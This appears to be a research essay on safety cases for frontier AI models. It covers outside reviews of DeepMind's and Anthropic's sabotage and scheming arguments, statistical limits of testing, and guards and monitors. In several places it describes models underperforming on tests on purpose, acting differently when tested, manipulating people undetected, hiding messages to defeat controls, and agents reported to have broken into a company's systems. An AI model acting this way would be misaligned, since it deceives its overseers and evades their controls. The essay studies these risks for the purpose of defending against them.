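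The evidence that a model needs both abilities was even weaker. DeepMind cited two works for the "expert consensus" on situational awareness. The reviewers agreed that these connect situational awareness with deliberate scheming, but neither shows how much awareness a model would need. One also discusses failures that require no situational awareness, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in how its developers score it. To support its claim about human oversight, DeepMind promised "threat modelling and examples" but offered only a short comparison with employees.

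It is less clear how much Assurance 2.0 contributed to these findings. The reviewers had studied the method the week before they first read DeepMind's paper. On that first reading, before any structured analysis, they noticed many of the problems and saw that the case was incomplete. Those with the most experience of AI and safety noticed the most. The two who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its results "not directly useful".

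The structured analysis also left some of the early doubts undeveloped. One was that DeepMind had considered whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. Another was that DeepMind presents its argument as one about inability, although it depends on human oversight and so is partly a control argument. The review is good evidence that experienced outsiders can find serious faults. To show that Assurance 2.0 helps them, someone would have to give the same case to a second team that did not use it.

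### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases. In each, they argue that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, without trying to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

The first concerns the tests, on which a model might underperform on purpose. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no measures to prevent or detect it. A model would need some awareness of its situation to do this, so DeepMind was partly assuming what the tests were meant to show. The reviewers add that a developer can't rely on behavioural tests alone when a mistake could do so much harm.

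In the second, the reviewers criticise the comparison between AI models and employees. A model can work much faster than a person and produce more than anyone has time to check. Copies of one model may also all make the same mistake, which rarely happens with a thousand employees. They cite a DeepMind test in which models influenced people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. DeepMind had raised several of these doubts itself, including the risk that a company would weaken oversight to save money.

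The third counter-case is about the company. The reviewers say that engineers in other critical industries never rely on product tests alone. They also want evidence that the company controls changes to the model, protects its testing software from interference, employs competent safety staff and gives someone the authority to stop a release. Otherwise, a good test result for one version may be weak evidence about the next.

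This requirement is fair for a decision to deploy a model, but strange for a research paper about tests. Phuong and colleagues could hardly have proved that Google has a good safety culture, though they could have said that their conclusion depends on it.

### Can an accident disprove a claim about sabotage?

The reviewers cite two accidents to challenge the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

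These accidents can't show how often oversight catches a saboteur, because nobody at either company was trying to do damage, whereas DeepMind was writing about a model that is. Suppose that code review catches 9,999 of every 10,000 dangerous changes. If engineers make 100,000 such changes by mistake, about ten will get through, but a saboteur who tries once has only a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers count as severe.

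The reply works only if DeepMind's claim is limited to scheming. Most of its paper is about severe harm through scheming, but its top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". The reviewers asked DeepMind what it meant and understood the broad wording to be deliberate. They took the claim to be that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On that reading, the CrowdStrike accident counts directly against the claim, because a misaligned model could also write a faulty update by mistake.

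The accident is weaker evidence about the narrower claim on scheming, but it does show that one approved change can do enormous damage and that a change can be approved without being cleverly disguised. This makes DeepMind's premise that a saboteur would need exceptional stealth less certain.

A case of deliberate deception would be a better test, but the reviewers mention one only in passing. A trader at the French bank Société Générale hid unauthorised trades that by 2008 had cost the bank billions of euros. He wanted to make money, not to harm the bank, but he deceived the people who were supposed to check his work. DeepMind could respond by limiting its top claim to scheming and producing evidence on how often ordinary oversight catches people who hide their actions.

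### Was it a research paper or a reason to deploy?

The reviewers judged DeepMind's argument by the standard they would apply to a decision to deploy a model, though they weren't sure DeepMind had used the argument that way. The published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, which suggests that it played some part in the decision to deploy that model. But in its safety framework, published later, DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The missing hazard analysis is a serious omission if DeepMind relied on the paper to deploy the model, but it can be left for later work if the paper was only research.

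DeepMind deserves credit for publishing its argument and releasing the tests for others to use, which made the criticism possible. Barrett and colleagues call the argument unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters compared with most public justifications for deploying frontier models. They list 20 defeaters and mark ten as ones DeepMind had already identified. They also say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not peculiar to DeepMind.

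DeepMind clarified its top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the published review includes no response from the company. A longer exchange might have dealt with some of the objections quickly, for example by establishing what "internal deployment" meant.

The review might also have taken too long. DeepMind applied its argument to the tested models and their immediate successors within four months, and one round of review took three months. Reviewers who started on the day of publication would have had about a month left to discuss their findings with the company.

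### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had more access when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Like a safety case, each report presents an argument for a conclusion about risk. The first, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, put the risk of sabotage by the models at "very low but not negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without the parts it planned to remove before publication, as well as other materials. Anthropic also published an internal review.

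*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* called Anthropic's report the first time that a developer had made something like a safety case for a model, though DeepMind had arguably done so in an argument published several months earlier. But Anthropic did more than DeepMind to open its reasoning to outside criticism before publication.

In 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and explained how its two reviews differed. It again saw an unredacted text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, although more analysis would have improved it in places. Barrett and colleagues could not check DeepMind in a comparable way because they had only its public documents.

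METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument about the risk that its models would automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. METR also objects that the argument overlooks the possibility of a model that greatly speeds up AI research without automating all of it. Someone who had read only the public report could have made this second objection, because it concerns the reasoning and not the hidden evidence.

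Access also lets reviewers judge material withheld from the public. In its report on a later model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it removed some text to prevent misuse or protect commercial secrets, and that it will ask reviewers with access to that text whether the removals were appropriate. Readers of the public version have to trust those reviewers, who in turn have to trust that Anthropic has shown them everything important. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's August 2026 report covers an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Outsiders reading a safety case would be unlikely to discover such an incident if the company left it out.

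An outside review can establish that an argument fails to support its conclusion, but not that the conclusion is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been incapable of severe harm even though DeepMind's evidence for this was weak. A dangerous model can also have a safety case in which reviewers find no faults, especially if they see only what the developer chooses to show them.

The reviewers may be biased as well. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's tendency to look for supporting evidence. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues compared this arrangement to a trial, where the defence and the prosecution each argue one side. But a trial also has a judge or jury, who can reject weak arguments from either side. Nobody had that role in the DeepMind review, so readers have to decide for themselves which of the 20 defeaters matter.

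A safety case should be reviewed before the release decision it supports. The review of DeepMind's argument appeared about a year after the argument, and METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March 2026, the month after Anthropic released the model. Both reviews came in time to improve the next safety case, but too late to affect the original decision to release.

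## How much evidence would a critical use of a general-purpose model need?

The reviewers of DeepMind's argument rated its evidence moderate at best, but did not say how much would have been enough. Engineers can calculate the minimum evidence needed for a claim about how often a system fails. If several assumptions hold, a hospital could show by testing alone that a model makes a dangerous mistake in at most one request in 10,000. Testing alone could not show that a model, or even ordinary software, meets the standard for an aircraft's flight controls.

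### Why more testing is not enough

Developers of everyday software test a program, repair the faults they find and release it. This works well when failures do little harm, but each further improvement takes more testing than the last. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

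Testers find the common faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of operation. A tester with one machine would never see such a fault, but customers running 5,000 machines between them would see it about once a year.

If a bridge carries 100 lorries in a test, engineers can infer that it will carry 50 in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no comparable measure of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under heavier loads. Language models are similar. A model that solves a hard chemistry problem may still get a simple dose wrong.

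Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers of critical systems need different methods, not just more effort with everyday ones. The targets are extremely strict. Civil aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains with a limit of one in a trillion. The aircraft limit is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

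### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake with probability p on each request. The chance that it handles n independent requests without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli start from the same formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If testers see no mistakes in n requests, they can rule out values of p that would have made that result unlikely, which usually means a chance of less than 5%.

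1. At the limit, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Taking natural logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3.
4. The upper limit on p is therefore about 3/n.

The 95% describes the test rather than the model, and means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, at least 95 out of 100 test runs of this length would have contained at least one failure.

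| Tolerable rate | Clean trials needed | What this involves |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 conversations | 300 | The eye hospital's simulated conversations |
| One in 10,000 requests | 30,000 | 1,000 hours of a doctor's time, at two minutes per answer |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years on one machine |

A single mistake in 30,000 requests would raise the upper limit on the model's failure rate from one in 10,000 to about one in 6,300. The developer may want to correct the mistake and still count the 29,999 successes, but the correction could introduce a worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini say the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be running the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

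They also calculate that, to an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for any period without failure has an even chance of running that long again. An even chance of surviving another billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours would take three times as long.

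Testers can save time by running many copies at once. Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, they estimated, one machine would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 machines the average wait would fall to 114 years, but they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten machines because such systems are so expensive.

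Copies of a language model are much cheaper, and a million of them could run for three billion hours in about four months. But they would need three billion hours of realistic and varied situations, because copies that all replayed the same thousand hours would provide only a thousand hours of evidence. Only a simulator could supply that many situations, and engineers would then have to show that it was accurate enough.

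### Where language models break the rule

The 3/n rule holds only if the test requests resemble the ones the model will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in one environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it for another. A hospital can sample its own patients' messages, but the developer of a public chatbot has no stable population of requests to sample because people keep finding new uses for it.

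The assumption fails completely against an attacker, who will keep using a request that works even if random testing would find it only once in a million trials. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test causes a similar problem, because the tests then don't sample the behaviour it would show in real use.

Trials also have to be independent. Suppose the testers write 300 questions and have a program reword each one 100 times. If the model's success depends on the question and not the wording, they have 300 trials rather than 30,000, and the upper limit is one in 100.

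The system also has to stay the same, including the model, its instructions and any tools it uses. If it were updated every month, the hospital would have only a month to complete its 30,000 trials and use the result.

Finally, someone has to recognise each failure. Butler and Finelli note that checking whether an answer is correct can take much longer than producing it. If the doctors who mark the answers miss half of the dangerous answers, the hospital needs 60,000 trials with no detected failures to support the same claim.

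A hospital that uses a fixed model for one job, with patients who want it to work, can come close to meeting these conditions. A company that offers the same model to the public can't, mainly because it doesn't know what a representative request is and some of its users are hostile.

A developer could try to make up the difference with other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company whose development method has succeeded n times out of n. With no other information, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight models without a disaster, the probability that the ninth also avoids one is 90%, which is too low if the disaster would be severe. Even that figure is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the ninth model resembles the first eight.

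Aviation doesn't meet its own target by testing either. One aviation software standard set no numerical requirement for software errors, on the grounds that the available methods of estimating error rates didn't deserve enough confidence. The general standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also describes extremely high reliability as difficult to demonstrate this way. Safety engineers therefore can't fairly criticise AI developers for lacking a statistical proof that the engineers themselves lack. Aviation instead has a long record of flights and designers who understand how their software works.

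### Putting the trust somewhere else

Nobody has that understanding of a large neural network, so *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends trusting the model as little as possible. Engineers would surround it with guards, use components of different designs that are less likely to share a fault, and add several layers of protection so that one failure isn't enough to cause harm. In a 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby complain that attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they consider the wrong way round.

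Under British nuclear industry guidance cited by Littlewood and Strigini, designers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. If a plant needs better protection, they must add a separate safety mechanism. A regulator could set a similar limit for language models, perhaps one failure in 100 requests, and require developers to provide any further protection by other means.

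Guards are easiest to build when a few simple measurements show whether the system is still safe. Bloomfield and Rushby call the safe region of operation a viability domain. Operators of a nuclear reactor don't need a detailed picture of the core, because the temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity show whether it is within safe limits. Similarly, an insulin pump might use a language model to suggest doses but stop delivery whenever the patient's glucose falls below a fixed level, regardless of why the model suggested the dose.

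A guard also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. The pump can stop for an hour, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its designers have to provide a simpler way to keep flying. As well as planning for recovery, Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to prevent errors, correct them before they affect the service and, if that fails, fall back to a state with little or no loss.

### The arithmetic of a guard

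Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in one request in 100, and a guard misses one mistake in 100. If the two fail independently, one request in 10,000 leads to harm. But the figure that matters is how often the guard misses the mistakes this model actually makes:

probability of harm = probability that the model errs × probability that the guard misses the error

If the guard misses 20% of the model's actual mistakes, the result is one in 500, which is 20 times worse.

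This can happen even if different companies built the model and the guard and they share no data. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another program is more likely to fail on it too. The following example uses invented numbers for a million requests.

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
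| Model's mistakes | 0 | 10,000 (20%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| Share of mistakes the guard would miss | 0 | 20% | 1%, if testers planted mistakes at random |
| Mistakes that get through | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 (one in 500) |

The model makes all its mistakes where the guard is weakest, so 2,000 mistakes in a million requests get through. Testers who planted mistakes at random would measure a miss rate of 1% and predict that 100 would get through.

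Experiments with ordinary software have shown the same effect. Butler and Finelli describe one by Knight and Leveson, who obtained 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say that such experiments suggest different versions improve reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. So a second component is worth having, but a developer can't multiply the two failure rates to get the rate at which both fail together.

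Wrongly assuming that programs fail independently can greatly understate a system's failure rate. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that run once a second and vote on the answer. Each program fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, it could fail as often as about once in 100 hours.

The hospital could avoid the assumption by testing the guard on the model's actual mistakes. To show that the guard misses at most one in 100, it would need about 300 mistakes, all of which the guard caught. But a model that errs once in 100 requests needs about 30,000 requests to make 300 mistakes, which is about as many as the hospital would need to test the model and guard together. Butler and Finelli similarly conclude that using several programs that vote doesn't reduce the testing needed unless engineers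 can assume the programs fail independently. A guard still makes the system safer, but it reduces the testing needed only if engineers have some other reason to trust it.

A miss rate of 20% may even be optimistic, judging by published measurements of AI oversight. In the test that Barrett's team cited against DeepMind, models influenced people undetected 35% to 56% of the time. If those people were the only safeguard and a model tried to influence them in one task in 100, it would succeed undetected in about one task in 290 at the lower rate and one in 180 at the higher. To keep undetected successes to one task in 10,000, attempts would have to be limited to about one task in 3,500 at the lower rate, or one in 5,600 at the higher.

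The one in 100 is an assumption, so the example gives only a rough idea of the gap.

False alarms can also make a guard ineffective. Suppose the guard catches 80 of the 100 mistakes in 10,000 requests but also stops 5% of the good answers. Staff would see about 495 false alarms alongside the 80 mistakes. If they begin to approve stopped answers without reading them, the mistakes the guard caught will get through.

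### When can anyone build a guard?

Bloomfield and Rushby say that a guard is appropriate when a result is hard to produce but easier to check. A hospital rota is a good example, because it may take hours to write one that suits everybody, but a short program can confirm that every shift has a nurse. Engineers can read and verify that program, so their confidence in it doesn't depend on how often the model fails. Other tasks are less convenient:

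| What the model produces | A simple check | What the check can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| A speed for a delivery robot | It is below the limit | The corridor is crowded and the limit is too high |
| A dose of a drug | It is below the maximum for the patient's weight | The patient needs a different drug |
| A summary of a patient's notes | Every drug in the summary appears in the notes | The summary leaves out an allergy |
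| Advice to a worried patient | None that covers most of the danger | Harmless-sounding advice is wrong for this patient |

The last row is the hardest because the same words can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. "Rest and see how you feel tomorrow" is reasonable advice for a cold but could be fatal after a heart attack. To tell the difference, a guard has to assess the symptoms about as well as the model does. In practice the guard would probably be another language model, which may be unreliable on the same cases.

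Even a speed limit is less simple on a public road, because the guard may need the positions of other vehicles. It usually gets these from a perception system built with machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, say that from the dependability perspective nobody can assure the accuracy of such a system. If the guard relies on the same cameras and network as the car's main software, both may fail to detect the same cyclist.

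Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software need not be extremely reliable. The eye hospital could take the most dangerous job away from the model. Each morning, an ordinary program would send every patient three fixed questions about pain, redness and vision, and immediately alert a nurse if an answer was worrying or the patient had not replied by noon. The language model would handle only other questions, such as when the patient can drive again.

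The hospital would then need much less evidence about whether the model reliably asks about redness. It would still have to test whether the model reassures patients who should be worried, because a patient who has just heard that a red eye is normal may answer "no" when asked about redness the next morning.

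## Do safety engineers and AI safety institutes work together, and has it changed anything?

Safety engineers can calculate how little a test run without failures proves, but they rarely get to test a frontier model before its release. AISI does get this access, and it has had a research programme on safety cases since 2024. Engineers have presented work at AISI's conference and joined AI governance researchers on a few part-time projects. One AISI team now uses hazard analysis methods from nuclear power and aviation, but it is harder to establish whether contact with engineers led the team to adopt them.

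### From the 2024 programme to the Berkeley conference

When AISI announced its programme in August 2024, it wanted to be a hub for research on safety case sketches, which are detailed guesses at how an argument for a future model might go. It had already started research collaborations with Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), two frontier AI companies and one other organisation, but it was only "talking" to researchers in system safety. It began its recruitment with machine-learning scientists.

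AISI was also unsure how much structure a frontier safety case should have, although engineers value structure highly. It expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, however structured the case was. The argument that Barrett's team later added to the cyber template gives both sides some support, because it exposed the developer's assumptions about monitoring but couldn't establish whether they were true.

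Three months later, AISI brought some engineers into the discussion. It held the invitation-only *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024) with GovAI in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November, for about 100 people. In the call for submissions, AISI asked twice what developers could learn from other industries, once about their safety frameworks and once about how they manage risk internally.

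The invitations still went mostly to people who already worked on AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request lists more than 40 organisations. Four are obviously connected with safety-critical engineering: the University of York, City University of London, the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. MIT, where Leveson developed STPA, is also on the list, but the department withheld the names of individuals, so the list doesn't show whether she was invited. Some of the invited organisations may not have attended.

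The institute had asked for advice from other industries, and Bloomfield and Rushby gave it in their conference paper. They introduced themselves as "outsiders" who were neither AI researchers nor developers, and matched their findings to two of the organisers' questions: how to strengthen existing frameworks, and how the frameworks would have to change as AI became more capable.

AISI acknowledged the difficulties in early 2025, when it published the paper by Hilton and colleagues that York later criticised. In the accompanying post, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, admit that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. They list four things that researchers don't know:

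- how to word the top claim
- which notation works best
- how to quantify confidence in an argument
- how far arguments and test results generalise

Engineers have worked on the first three for decades, though they haven't settled how to quantify confidence either. The fourth depends much more on machine learning. Judging by this list alone, the institute needed help with subjects that York and Adelard teach.

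The post also describes who would use a safety case. Its writer sends it to a red team, which either returns it with criticisms or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. If someone later posts a jailbreak on social media, the company's response team can check whether the case already covers it. This is partly what York wants when it calls for safety cases to be used throughout a system's life, although the post gives only a short example and not a working process.

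### An engineer among 90 authors

John McDermid of York co-wrote the 2025 and 2026 editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, but his authorship alone is weak evidence that safety engineers influenced it. Feakins and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition relied on Clymer and colleagues and on Buhl and colleagues to define safety cases. It also cited the suggestion by Clymer and colleagues that reviewers should read risk cases, which McDermid's colleagues at York consider a mistake.

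The 2026 edition has about 90 authors, so we shouldn't expect any one of them to determine what it says about safety cases. But York's engineers had been consulted, so a lack of consultation can hardly explain why the frontier definition spread.

Institutes outside Britain also use some of the engineers' vocabulary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists "system safety assessment" as one of five topics under risk assessment. Its chapter on building trustworthy systems covers specification and validation, then design, then verification, which is roughly the order an aircraft engineer would follow. Shared headings are weak evidence of shared methods, though, because two people can both use the heading "verification" and expect very different tests.

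### The bodies in between

York has two centres that could train people in both fields. One is the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which published the BIG argument. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* describes the centre as a partnership between the university and the Foundation, a British charity that funds work on engineering safety. McDermid directs the centre and Habli is its research director.

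The other is SAINTS, a centre for doctoral training in safe AI systems, funded by the public funder UK Research and Innovation. Three SAINTS members wrote York's critique of frontier safety cases. One of them, Phillip Morgan, also works at York Law School. They took the critique to a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, so they were addressing the people they criticised. They also called for "stronger collaboration" between safety engineers and frontier specialists, though their own paper has no author from an AI company or a safety institute.

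Arcadia Impact has done more to put the two kinds of expert in one team. Its AI Governance Taskforce recruits mid-career and senior professionals for 12-week research projects. For its winter 2026 group, Arcadia Impact (2026) advertised a project called "Stress-testing a loss of control safety case", with guidance from Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety frameworks. This project appears to have produced the review of DeepMind's argument, because the dates fit and Papadatos helped plan that review.

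In the summer, the safety engineer Bloomfield and Elizabeth Dearden-Williams of AISI taught in the same Arcadia Impact programme, but on separate projects. Bloomfield's project was on how a safety review can help people understand a system, and Dearden-Williams's was on risk scenarios for governments.

These are small efforts. Participants work unpaid for eight hours a week, so each gives a project about 96 hours, or 12 working days. That was enough time to find serious gaps in a published argument, but it is much too little to follow a model from the first decisions about its training data to its release, as York recommends.

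The institute could support longer projects. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* says the institute encourages outside research through grants and "problem books", which set out open questions for others to work on. The three questions about claims, notation and confidence would be obvious candidates.

### What changed at AISI?

The research agenda also lets readers compare AISI's approach with the one it announced in 2024. The agenda is undated, but AISI calls one of its activities new for 2025, so the comparison may cover little more than a year.

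| Feature | AISI's programme, August 2024 | AISI's later agenda | Connection with engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System boundary | A sketch should specify where the model runs, the controls around it and what the red team may do | Safety cases concern a system in a "specified environment"; AISI expects to draw control diagrams of AI companies | Plausible: STPA uses such diagrams |
| Hazard analysis | The work starts from loss of control and autonomy, with no method for finding other hazards | One team maps dangers with fault trees and STPA | Clear: AISI says that it adapted these from other industries |
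| Life cycle | Arguments about training or deployment | Tests before and after release; research on cyber safeguards throughout a model's life | Not visible |
| Stated confidence | A warning that the first sketches would not justify high confidence | Statistical methods for uncertainty in test results, but not in whole arguments | Not visible |
| Outside review | Informal attacks on the sketches, and publication where possible | AISI tests companies' models and tells them what it finds | Weak: many others wanted outside review |

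Hazard analysis has changed the most. AISI's Autonomous Systems team first maps the dangers with fault trees and STPA, then studies the controls that companies have or plan to have. It uses safety case sketches to work out which abilities would defeat those controls, and builds tests for those abilities. For example, if a company relied on its agents being unable to communicate with one another, the team would want to know whether a model can hide a message in ordinary text.

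This is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby asked for in Berkeley, where they criticised frontier frameworks for going straight to tests without analysing hazards. The timing is consistent with AISI having taken their advice, but AISI doesn't say who introduced the methods, and a team could learn STPA from Leveson's published handbook without a safety engineer's help. The agenda also doesn't suggest that the whole institute has changed. The cyber team starts from attack scenarios it draws up with government security experts, and doesn't mention either method.

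AISI also widened the range of harms it studies. Its new work for 2025, on societal resilience, covers over-reliance on AI, unreliable outputs, labour market changes and the mass spread of AI-generated content.

The list closely resembles the everyday harms that Bloomfield and Rushby had described in Berkeley, but many economists and campaigners had the same worries, so this looks more like coincidence than influence.

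The conference can't have prompted AISI's interest in counter-cases, because AISI said in August 2024, three months before the event, that it wanted people to search for them. The idea may still have come from engineers, since Bloomfield had recommended counter-cases in guidance on CAE (Claims, Arguments, Evidence) in 2020. The cyber template acknowledges the influence of earlier templates for autonomous vehicles, so engineers' publications influenced the institute there too. Influence through publications is easier to document than influence through meetings.

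Outside review has several origins, including work by GovAI and METR, which are not safety-engineering organisations. GovAI developed ways for third parties to check whether companies keep to their own safety frameworks, and METR reviewed Anthropic's reports. Safety engineers had more influence on how the DeepMind review was done, because it followed Assurance 2.0, than on the idea of doing such a review. OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that incident explains the timing better than York's criticism does.

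The current state of the UK programme is hard to judge. In the list of publications AISI had issued by June 2026, the latest item labelled "Safety Cases" dates from 5 June 2025. In June and July 2026, AISI wrote about the computing power that agents need in tests, mistakes in the settings of its own cloud platform, and a joint statement with Germany. AISI says that research on safety cases takes place "across our teams", so it may have absorbed them into other work, but the programme may also have shrunk without an announcement.

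### What gets in the way

Engineers outside the institute have the most trouble with access. Barrett and colleagues say that closer contact with DeepMind could have let them reject the safety case and ask for what was missing, such as the hazard analysis, before spending more time on it. They suggest that a company with secrets to protect should at least state that further evidence exists, explain what it contributes to the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

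AISI can see more than outside engineers because it tests models before release, but it says its work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and research aims. An engineer might therefore recommend a test that AISI has already run.

Technology can solve part of the problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without either side revealing its secrets. Both sides first approved the code that would run. The encrypted test questions and the model's weights then went into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of Google's computers. Only AVERI could decrypt and mark the answers. Singapore's institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions.

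An enclave protects the developer against leaks and prevents it from training on the evaluator's questions. It would not have helped Barrett's team much, because they lacked documents about the system and its oversight, and an enclave cannot provide a hazard analysis if nobody has written one.

Lloyd's Register Foundation found a similar difficulty among companies that buy AI, which often lack the information to assess its risks, for example because they don't know where the training data came from. It also found that existing assurance frameworks can't deal with AI's effects on people and organisations. This admission comes from a charity that funds safety engineers, and it gives those engineers a reason to learn from AI researchers as well as advise them.

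Speed is a problem for both AISI and safety engineers. AISI writes its sketches well before the models exist, so it has to guess many of the details. It thinks a detailed sketch is easier to check for holes than a general template, but admits that a detailed sketch will apply to fewer systems. Engineers are more used to reviewing a particular design, which takes time. Barrett and colleagues wonder whether reviewers should join earlier in development. A reviewer could then check the hazard analysis while the model was still training and leave only the test results until the end. But a reviewer who has helped shape a safety case for a year may find it harder to reject.

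Few people know both fields. AISI mentions machine learning, engineering, cybersecurity, biology and social science among its staff's skills, without saying whether "engineering" includes safety engineering. For some of Barrett's reviewers, the DeepMind project was their first work on safety cases. They recommend a short course for such teams:

1. Each member reads the background material alone, and the team then discusses it.
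2. An expert on safety cases runs a workshop with examples from other reviews.
3. The team reviews a small safety case that another team has already assessed, and compares the results.

Within weeks, a course like this could teach an AI researcher to spot a missing hazard analysis, but it couldn't supply years of experience with what goes wrong in real systems. Safety engineers would need their own course on how models behave in tests, including how a model might underperform on purpose.

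The two sides also start with different harms. AISI prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. A February review of AI safety research by Lloyd's Register Foundation (2026) has chapters on critical infrastructure, workers and the environment. It covers the energy AI consumes and the people who label training data, neither of which is among AISI's priorities.

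Safety engineers and AISI both list infrastructure among their interests. AISI wants to track the risks of building AI into essential services, and a safety case for AI that controls the pumps at a waterworks would suit both groups. The engineers would have a defined system with known users and a physical hazard, and the institute could test whether an attacker or the model itself could bypass the safety controls.
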